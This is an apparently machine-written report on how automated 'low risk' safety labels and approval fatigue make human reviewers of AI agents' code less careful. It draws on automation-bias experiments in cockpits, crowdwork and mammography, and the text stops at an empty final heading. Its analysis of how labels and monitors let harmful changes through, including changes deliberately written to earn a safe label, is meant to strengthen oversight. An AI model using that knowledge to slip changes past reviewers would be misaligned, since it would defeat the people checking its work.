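# Automated Safety Labels and Reviewer Complacency in the Oversight of AI Agents

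## What a safety label is and how it can change a review

A safety label is an automated verdict or score that marks a piece of work as probably safe before a person has decided whether to accept it. Software developers increasingly see these labels on the work of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. The person responsible for approving the work sees the label next to it. It is an open question whether people who see the label look less carefully and let more harm through as a result, even when they are free to ignore the label.

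### From the agent to the reviewer

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to speed up a slow order page. The agent edits four files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a set of proposed code edits that someone reviews before they are merged into the main code. The code-hosting site GitHub says its AI assistant, Copilot, also works on a task, opens a pull request and then requests a review from the person who assigned the task. GitHub advises that person to check the pull request thoroughly before merging it. If a project requires approvals, that person's approval does not count, so another reviewer must approve it. Some agents also wait for the user's permission before running a command. In this report, "change" means anything an agent submits for review or permission, from a single command to a whole pull request.

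Now suppose a second program reads the shop's pull request first and adds the line "low risk, advisory" at the top. Three of the four edited files contain only faster database queries. The fourth accidentally loosens the check on who may open an order, so any customer can read another customer's address. The label is wrong, and the reviewer cannot know this without reading the fourth file.

Code review is under pressure in 2026 because agents have made code much quicker to write than to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta more than doubled in length within a year, and that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers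 and leaders say the AI agents that…*), though the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells automated code review.

### Verdicts, lists of problems and gates

The shop's label is invented, but products already attach similar ones. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an "approval assessment", which signals whether the pull request is ready to approve. Greptile, which also sells AI code review, gives each pull request a confidence score from 0 to 5. Its *Anatomy of a Review* describes a score of 5/5 as "Production ready" and lists the corresponding action as "Merge".

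Both products also list the problems they find, with a severity for each, and a listed problem is easier to check than a verdict. If a comment flags line 40, the reviewer can look at that line and see whether the problem is real. "Low risk" covers every line, so she can only check it by doing the whole review. An empty list, though, is more like a verdict. According to GitHub, if Copilot reviews code in Visual Studio, a program for writing code, and finds nothing to criticise, the developer sees a message that it "did not comment on any files". A hurried reader could easily take that for an all-clear.

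A note on who wrote the code is different from a safety label. Meta's review system, for instance, sorts changes by human or automated authorship before it applies any other test. Knowing that an agent wrote a change may make a reviewer more or less suspicious, but the reviewer is then reacting to the change's origin. If an experiment adds an authorship note and a safety label together, researchers cannot tell which of them altered the review.

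The other distinction is between advisory labels and gates. An advisory label leaves the decision with the reviewer, while a gate is an automated verdict that itself lets a change through or stops it. The same software can supply either. By default, Copilot's assessment does not count towards a project's required approvals, but an administrator can make its approval count as a colleague's would. The administrator can also restrict that power to certain files, and the approval lapses if anyone adds new code afterwards. Greptile has a similar setting that lets a clean 5/5 review approve a pull request without a human reviewer, up to a level of risk that the customer chooses. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* rules out changes to logins, billing, database migrations and other critical parts at every risk level.

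"Advisory" therefore describes the label's status under the project's rules, not how people use it. If the shop's reviewer approves everything marked "low risk" without opening it, the label works as a gate in practice, but the record still shows a human approval.

### Words for leaning on a machine

Psychologists who study automation have names for two ways such a review can go wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a reviewer sees "low risk", skims the edits and approves them. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, and it usually shows up as a pattern over many reviews rather than in a single one.

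Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The shop's reviewer makes one if she never examines the fourth file because nothing drew her attention to it. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation. She makes one if she notices the loosened check and finds it odd, but approves the change anyway because the assessment is favourable. Both errors result in a false negative, a harmful item that passes as safe. The software produced the first false negative when it labelled the change safe, and the reviewer adds a second when she approves it.

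*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. The underlying studies are much older than coding agents, so they cannot establish how programmers behave today. But they give some reason to doubt that the word "advisory" is enough to protect a reviewer, since it amounts to an instruction to keep thinking.

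The condition about competing tasks fits users of agents rather well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on earlier research, points out that these users pursue their own goals while supervising the agent. It also describes anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer sees a label at the top of a pull request before judging the change.

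Habituation is the fading of attention after many similar, harmless items, and it can happen without a label. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as "approval fatigue", in which users of the company's coding agent click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The requests contain no safety verdict. So if the shop's reviewer has already approved fifty harmless changes this week, she may look quickly at the next one more because of those fifty than because it is labelled "low risk". To isolate the label's effect, a researcher has to compare labelled and unlabelled changes at the same point in a run of reviews.

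### Why reading less closely can be sensible

A reviewer can be right to spend less time on labelled changes, because attention is limited. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that treated code review as work constrained by attention. A good label shows reviewers which changes need deeper scrutiny. In the survey that Kerner reported, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know this.

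Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are harmful (an unrealistically high share, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). The software labels 800 changes "low risk", including 20 harmful ones, and flags the other 200, including 80 harmful ones, for closer attention. Then 2.5% of the changes labelled "low risk" are harmful, compared with 40% of the flagged ones. A flagged change is sixteen times as likely to be harmful, so it makes sense to read the flagged changes more carefully.

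Short reading times alone can't show that a reviewer is complacent, because we also need to know how much checking would have been right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out such a standard for a flight simulation in which people handle several tasks and a machine handles one. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, so what participants did can be compared with the best they could have done. In that simulation, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so reliability alone did not justify looking less often. The penalties are different in code review, and the best strategy may well be different too, so we would need to work it out before calling a reviewer complacent or efficient.

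### The arithmetic

Whether labels help overall depends on how often the software is wrong about harmful changes and on how far the reviewer shifts her attention. Let m be the share of harmful changes that the software labels safe. Let h0 be the reviewer's catch rate without labels, meaning the share of harmful changes that she stops. With labels in place she has two catch rates: hs on harmful changes labelled safe and hf on harmful changes that the software flags. Her overall catch rate is then

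catch rate with labels = m × hs + (1 − m) × hf

and labels improve the catch only if this figure exceeds h0.

Suppose she catches half of the harmful changes unaided (h0 = 0.5). With labels she relaxes on the ones marked safe and concentrates on the rest, so that hs = 0.2 and hf = 0.8. For 100 harmful changes, three values of m give these results:

| Share of harmful changes labelled safe (m) | Caught among those labelled safe | Caught among those flagged | Total caught with labels | Total caught without labels |
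|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 68 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 12 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 44 | 50 |

The labels go from helping to hurting when m rises above its break-even value, (hf − h0) / (hf − hs), which here is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The reviewer behaves the same way in every row, but her light reading of labelled changes is a sound use of time at m = 0.2 and complacency at m = 0.6. Even in the bottom row, the software does better than chance. It labels 60 of the 100 harmful changes "low risk", whereas about 80 would have received that label if it had assigned its 800 labels at random. The reviewer would still have done better to ignore the label, because she relaxed more than its accuracy justified.

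The result also depends on how the reviewer uses the attention she saves. If she relaxes on labelled changes but spends the time on other work, hf stays at 0.5, and even the good label with m = 0.2 brings the total down to 44. Her employer may find the spare hours worth that loss of safety. If she instead concentrates on the flagged changes, her glance at the labelled ones adds very little. With m = 0.2 she could skip them, as a gate would let her, and still catch 64 of the 100.

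The total can improve while the result for some changes gets worse. At m = 0.2 the reviewer catches 18 more harmful changes than she did without labels, but she stops only 4 of the 20 that the software missed. Without labels she would have stopped 10 of those 20, if they were no harder to spot than the others. The shop's loosened check belongs to this group. The catch rate on this group matters more than the total to anyone worried about a kind of fault the software tends to miss, or about someone deliberately writing changes that will earn a safe label.

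The assumption of equal difficulty is a strong one. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the same formula in terms of misses, for specialists who read breast X-rays with software that highlights suspicious features. (In the symbols above, the miss rate is m × (1 − hs) + (1 − m) × (1 − hf).) They warned that specialists may do worse where the software has failed simply because those cases are hard for everyone. A low hs beside a high hf therefore does not show that the label did any harm, which can only be shown by comparing reviews of the same changes with and without the label.

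Their illustrative figures also show that the software's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much it helps the reader. They assumed that 90% of the cancers were easy to see and 10% were difficult. The reader missed 14% of the easy cancers when the software had highlighted them and 18% when it had not. For difficult cancers, the reader missed 40% and 90%. Overall, the reader missed 18.9%. Cutting the software's failures tenfold on easy cases lowered this only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cases lowered it to 17.1%. A code-review label that becomes nearly perfect on simple edits may similarly change little if reviewers would have spotted the faults in those edits anyway.

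The formula treats hs and hf as fixed, but Strigini and colleagues expected readers to change as they got to know the software. Readers might grow complacent about its prompts or get better at spotting its failures. A better machine might also make them less attentive without their noticing, so that a fall in m would also lower hs. Strigini and colleagues thought this effect might stay small in breast screening, because cancers are rare and the software seldom misses one, so readers see too few failures to notice that the rate has changed. For the same reason, a code reviewer has little chance of learning from her own experience whether m is nearer 0.2 or 0.6.

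## Laboratory experiments with a monitor that is usually right

In the 1990s, psychologists interested in aircraft cockpits ran a series of experiments using software that watched the instruments and was usually right. Unlike a code reviewer, the experimenters knew how often the software would fail, because they set the rate in advance. They also knew when each failure would come, and could count how many of the failures people caught.

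### Steady and changing reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the software missed. The software's reliability was the share of malfunctions it detected. This stayed either low or high for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

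An earlier report on the experiment, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), covers 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The software caught 14 of them at the high setting and nine at the low setting, leaving the participant to find the other two or seven, with ten seconds for each. Participants first practised all three tasks by hand. The researchers then told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, but added that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

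The two groups performed about equally at first. After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose software had constant reliability caught far fewer. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but never caught up with the other group.

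Both groups worked for the same length of time, so tiredness or habituation alone cannot explain the gap between them. The steady group was also no better at steering or fuel management than the other group, so it is unlikely that its members were sensibly saving effort on monitoring to use on those tasks.

It is less clear why steadiness should matter. Parasuraman and colleagues borrowed an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view as long as the device behaves the same way. If so, even a poor monitor can make people complacent if it is consistently poor. The data fit this, because people whose software missed seven malfunctions in sixteen did about as badly as people whose software missed two. But with 24 participants split across four subgroups, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

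### The same events with and without an aid

Everyone in that comparison had software monitoring the gauges, so it cannot show what people would have caught alone. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students fly a simulation. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response, and the other half had only their instruments.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the fullest account of the method. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Of the 100 events in the session that called for a response, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could miss events or give faulty information, and that their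 other instruments were always accurate, so the students could check the aid with a glance at the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one student followed none.

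| Type of event | Number of events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the overall score by five events, adding about eleven correct responses where it worked and losing about six where it failed. Skitka and colleagues wrote that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but this holds only for the events that the aid got wrong. Those events may matter more than the total in a cockpit or a payment system, where one miss may do enough harm to outweigh many routine successes.

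Both groups faced the same six unannounced events, so the experiment also avoids a problem that Strigini and colleagues raised about breast screening, where software may fail on the cases that are hard for everyone. These events were easy, and unaided students noticed almost all of them, though Skitka counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing. On the 88 routine events, where only the correct response counted, unaided students responded correctly to 82%. But the generous rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain the gap between miss rates of 3% and 41%.

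The students guessed, on average, that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Simply overrating the aid therefore does not explain why they missed two in five of the events it failed to announce. They tracked the target no better than the other group and reported just as much effort, so any attention the aid freed did not improve their tracking. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people did steer better when software took over another of their tasks, though such benefits generally shrank with practice.

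Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The correlations were fairly strong, at 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions followed. But the feeling could be a result of the errors rather than a cause, because students were asked about it at the end, when those who had stopped checking may have concluded that the aid had taken over the job.

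### Silence as an all-clear

When Skitka's aid detected no event, it displayed nothing, and students treated the absence of a warning as a reason not to look. The absence was real evidence, since an event is much less likely when an aid that reports 94% of events gives no warning. But the display looks the same whether nothing has happened or the aid has missed something. The "low risk" label on the online shop's pull request has the same defect, because a reviewer can't tell a false label from a true one by reading it.

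Parasuraman's simulation came closer to a printed label. A green "OK" light shone above the gauges, and a red light came on when the software detected a malfunction. When the software missed one, the green light stayed on, so participants saw a false "OK" next to a gauge that contradicted it.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 article on the ethics of such errors, treats a system's silence as something people can follow, just as they follow an explicit cue. It distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which people do not consult readily accessible contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. The flight simulations recorded button presses, so they cannot distinguish a student who never looked at the gauge from one who looked and deferred to the aid. The remedies would differ, because a reviewer with the weak form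 has to be prompted to open the file that contains the loosened check, while a reviewer with the strong form has already read it and needs grounds for trusting her own reading.

A written label may also be more persuasive than no warning. "Ready to approve" comes close to recommending an action, so it resembles the aid's wrong instructions, which students followed more often than they missed events the aid didn't announce. The comparison is loose because the two sets of events were different, but it gives no reason to think that an explicit label would do less harm than a missing warning.

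### Divided attention and expert pilots

When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people only the gauges to monitor, complacency disappeared. Participants detected the software's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was steady or changing. This fits the attentional account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention. If she neglects the steering, the aircraft drifts at once, but the software usually handles the gauges, so she shifts her attention towards the steering. She then sees fewer of the software's failures and has less reason to shift it back. Parasuraman and Manzey extended this account to automation bias, which earlier researchers had treated as a special case of biased decision-making.

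Skitka's explanations were more social. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), she said that people like short cuts. The article adds that people make less effort when they share a job, even with a computer, and that they tend to treat the computer as an authority. The single-task result favours attention as the explanation for missed events, since a wish to save effort or share responsibility should have affected people with one task as well. Deference is a more plausible explanation when the computer gave wrong instructions, because an instruction draws attention to the event and most students followed it anyway.

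Pilots also relied too heavily on automated warnings. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display showed a false engine fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

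### Training, reminders and accountability

The experiment on crews by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick qualifies the 2010 review's conclusion about training, because training reduced one kind of error but not the other. Skitka reports that 144 students took part, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they had to. They explained automation bias to the remaining students, described both kinds of error and told them to check every instruction. Half of all students also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

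Students who had learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could check. The order to check and the word "Verify" had no significant effect. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error, but the co-pilots also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do, so their attention was divided too.

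Students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, yet it made no measurable difference. The word "advisory" on a safety label is a less plain reminder, so it may not help either. The benefit of training may also not carry over to safety labels. If a label does harm mainly because reviewers never look at the faulty file, it causes the kind of error that training did not reduce.

Holding people accountable for their performance is another obvious remedy. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested it on pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. The accountability demands that the experimenters imposed on some pilots had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable, both for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This pattern came from a post hoc analysis,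 and careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. An employer can easily name the person responsible for each approval, but it is much harder to make that person feel responsible, and only the feeling was associated with fewer errors.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when describing their decisions, tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If code reviewers do the same, their own reports of whether they checked a file will be unreliable.

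### 2,784 people and an AI's suggestions

These earlier experiments are decades old and used simple aids. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test with 2,784 US crowdworkers, people paid to do short online tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant either accepted the figure or flagged it as wrong. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

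The researchers randomly varied three conditions. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants had to type in the correct figure when they flagged one, while others did not. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured everyone's performance on the same seven remaining tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

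People flagged fewer figures if they had to type a correction, so they accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. In a safety review, this shift towards acceptance could be harmful even if overall accuracy doesn't fall, because accepting a dangerous change usually does far more harm than querying a sound one. Objecting also takes more effort than approving in code review, where a reviewer can approve with a click but has to explain an objection and often go through a second round of review. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group flags.

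Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so the result doesn't show that making reviewers more sceptical would improve their performance. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views, which suggests that an ordinary group of crowdworkers leans towards acceptance.

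The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because participants were already doing their best or thought the prize too small or too hard to win. The first three figures had no lasting influence either, which is hard to reconcile with Langer's idea of an early, fixed impression. But the ten tables took only about nine minutes at the reported average times, whereas complacency in the flight simulation became clear only after about 20. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a longer task might have produced larger effects.

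Participants missed some errors for reasons that had little to do with attention. They caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions. Similarly, a programmer who doesn't know how the shop handles permissions could study the loosened check for an hour and still approve it. The experiment compared different reviewers and ways of arranging a review, but it had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it cannot show whether seeing those figures made anyone perform worse.

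### From gauges to code

The engine-fire trials with pilots give some reason to doubt that professionals would do better than students and crowdworkers, who have little at stake. So does the fact that neither accountability demands nor the bonus helped. But the engine-fire trials tested a single dramatic warning in a job with strict procedures for responding to warnings, and code reviewers have no such procedures for a "low risk" label.

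Skitka's students skipped a check that took a moment, while a reviewer may have to read hundreds of lines to verify a label, so she should be more tempted to skip it. However, the students had instruments they knew to be perfect, while she has only her own judgement. Her judgement is sometimes worse than the software's, and deferring to a good tool is then easier to defend. She can also work at her own pace, without ten-second limits, and can give a pull request her full attention if her employer allows it. The single-task result suggests that full attention would help a good deal. But most reviewers also have their own code to finish, which makes their situation more like that of the participants with several tasks.

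The failures in the laboratory were also frequent. Parasuraman's software missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes, and most of the measured suggestions in the emissions task were wrong. Harmful changes are much rarer in ordinary code, and rarity alone makes things harder to spot. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would remain a problem with software that was at least 99% reliable, but they did not test such software. None of these experiments required people to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Beck and colleagues call for tests of their findings where more is at stake, for example to see whether radiologists show the same patterns of trust when AI flags possible problems in medical scans.

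## Mammograms tagged as normal by software

Breast screening is closer to code review than the flight simulations were, because the readers are professionals and almost everything they look at is harmless. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, a set of four breast X-rays. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, and the screening finds no cancer in about 994 of every 1,000 women.

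Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. In the study, called PRAIM, radiologists saw a "normal" tag during their ordinary work. Eisemann and colleagues disclose that Vara, which sells the software, funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the report.

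### A tag before the reading, an alert after it

Vara's software scores every scan before a radiologist opens it. If the score is very low, the word "normal" appears next to the scan in the worklist, where the radiologist picks her next case. The tag is advisory, and she still reads the scan. The software rated 56.7% of all scans as normal.

The second feature, the "safety net", can show an alert only after the radiologist has read the scan and entered her assessment. If she assessed the scan as unsuspicious but the software rates it as highly suspicious, the viewer highlights the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider, and she accepts or rejects the suggestion. During her first reading, she can see that the scan has no "normal" tag, but this is a weak hint, because about 40% of scans have no tag and the software rates very few of those as highly suspicious.

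The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer. Neither radiologist used it for the 201,079 women in the control group. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

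Most of the extra cancers were probably found because of the safety net. The alert appeared for 2,233 women, radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and 204 turned out to have cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with an estimated total gain of 1.0. The second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 anyway, but the higher detection rate is mainly evidence about a warning shown after the reviewer has made a decision. It provides little evidence that a "normal" tag shown beforehand is harmless.

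### Radiologists chose when to use the software

Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan, and that choice determined the scan's group. Some chose after seeing the tag. They read all the tagged scans in Vara's viewer, then switched to their older software for the rest. They switched because enlarging all four images at once helps with suspicious cases, which Vara's viewer could not do at first, and because colleagues could more easily compare their annotations in a consensus conference if they had all used the same viewer.

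This habit put more easy scans in the AI group and more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They calculated that even a small difference in how often radiologists used the viewer for tagged and untagged scans could distort the comparison of detection rates by 13.6%. They therefore weighted the data to balance the two groups by software rating and radiologist. Before the weighting, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, so much of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. They also ran the same analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated effect was close to zero, at 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain.

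### How much of the 43% is due to the tag

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged scan and 67 seconds on each of the others, a difference that Eisemann and colleagues report as 43%. Tagged scans are easier, so radiologists would probably have read them faster even without the tag, and the time difference alone doesn't show that the tag made them hurry.

A fair comparison would use scans that the software rated normal but whose readers did not see the tag. The control group contained 107,164 scans rated normal, and most of their readers had presumably not seen the rating. Eisemann and colleagues could not use these scans because it was technically impossible to measure reading times in the control group. The 43% therefore combines the effect of the tag with the effect of easier scans. It may also include an effect of repetition, since Vara's viewer has a tab that shows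 only the tagged scans, one after another, for faster reading.

The missing comparison comes from a South Korean hospital, though for chest X-rays. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 radiologists as they read 18,680 X-rays in their daily work. The software analysed every image, but the radiologists could see its results during only two of the four months.

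| Software's result | Average reading time, result hidden | Average reading time, result visible |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 13.1 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Abnormality | 18.4 seconds | 18.6 seconds |

With the results visible, radiologists spent 42% less time on the X-rays that the software had passed than on those it had flagged, close to the 43% gap in PRAIM. When the results were hidden, they still spent 29% less time on the passed X-rays. Seeing the result shortened the reading of a normal X-ray by about 17%. If mammograms are similar, most of PRAIM's gap comes from the passed scans being easier to read, and the tag itself accounts for a smaller part.

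The Korean figures are not from a randomised experiment either. The radiologists read fewer abnormal X-rays in the months when they could see the AI results, and Shin and colleagues suspect the radiologists may have used the scores to pick out easy cases, much as the German radiologists did. Shin and colleagues also cite a study of health check-ups in which normal X-rays took longer to read with AI. We also cannot tell from a saving of two seconds on a normal X-ray whether anyone missed a disease.

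### Cancers in tagged scans

Reading tagged scans faster is easy to justify. In the control group, radiologists found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 scans that the software had rated normal and 12.5 per 1,000 among the rest, a rate about 54 times as high. Only 25 of the 1,202 cancers they found, or 2%, were in scans rated normal, far below the 50% at which the label in the invented shop example began to do harm.

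The remaining question is whether radiologists who saw the tag missed cancers that they would otherwise have found. Eisemann and colleagues give the counts for both groups, and from these we can work out the rates:

| Scans that the software rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
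| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in these scans 45% less often. This is weak evidence that the tag made them careless. The numbers are so small that a gap this large would arise by chance roughly 5% of the time, the rates are unadjusted, and different radiologists at different sites contributed to the two groups. The AI group's radiologists also sent just as many of these scans to a conference and recalled slightly more of the women, which doesn't look like blanket deference to the tag. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that automation bias from the tag may be useful because it discourages unnecessary recalls, but the raw counts do not show that either.

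If the AI group had found cancers in tagged scans at the control group's rate, it would have found 36 instead of 20. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, the 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 that doctors diagnosed after a safety-net alert. But the alert appears only on scans that the software rates as highly suspicious, so it can't help a woman whose cancer the software has tagged as normal. She depends entirely on the radiologists. For 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, so the other did not see the tag. A pull request with a single reviewer lacks the protection of a second reader who has not seen the label.

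These counts include only detected cancers. A cancer that the software and both radiologists missed would appear later, through symptoms or at the next screening. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to identify these cases. Until then, nobody can calculate what share of the cancers in tagged scans the radiologists caught.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

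Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing scans whose outcome they already know, including some that the software got wrong. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) used an older type of software that marks suspicious areas and leaves the image unmarked if it finds none. They gave 20 British film readers 60 cases, half of them cancers. The software had marked the wrong place in 11 of the 30 cancers and left nine unmarked. The readers had all used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers, and nobody told them it would do worse this time.

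The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, and only 21% of those the software had not marked. To check whether these cancers were hard for everyone, as Strigini and colleagues had warned, the researchers showed the same scans without the software's marks to 19 other readers. These readers recalled 68% of all the cancers and 46% of those the software had missed. The missed cancers were harder to detect, since the same readers recalled 90% of those the software had marked correctly. But difficulty alone cannot explain the fall from 46% to 21%. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the X-rays, readers without the marks still recalled 54% of the missed cancers, compared with 33% for readers with the marks.

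Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The readers with software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers (81% against 90%) and wrongly recalled fewer healthy women. Neither difference was statistically significant, but these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That would explain some, but probably not all, of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers.

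The readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something odd and dismissed it as harmless because the software had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues thought both had happened. The software was designed to point out places to look at, not to judge them, so the second explanation involves a use that nobody designed it for. That use is not unreasonable, however, because the software put an average of about two marks on each case, most of them false alarms, so an unmarked image was more informative than a marked one.

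Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham have since tried to separate the two explanations by tracking readers' eyes. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), ten experienced readers in England's screening programme read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a current commercial system. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to detect, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also paused on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort.

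That may be part of the explanation, but a 6% drop in how often readers' eyes came to rest seems too small to explain why cancer detections fell by nearly half. Some readers probably looked directly at a cancer and dismissed it. Looking less is also not always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately.

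The Nottingham readers also reacted unexpectedly to false alarms, making fewer mistakes with the AI than without it on healthy scans that it had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the AI. The AI put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%, and two readers then marked it. The low scores may have reassured them. If so, a low score next to a warning can act as a safety label, and a "low severity" rating in a code-review tool could have the same effect.

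### Experience and an explicit "normal"

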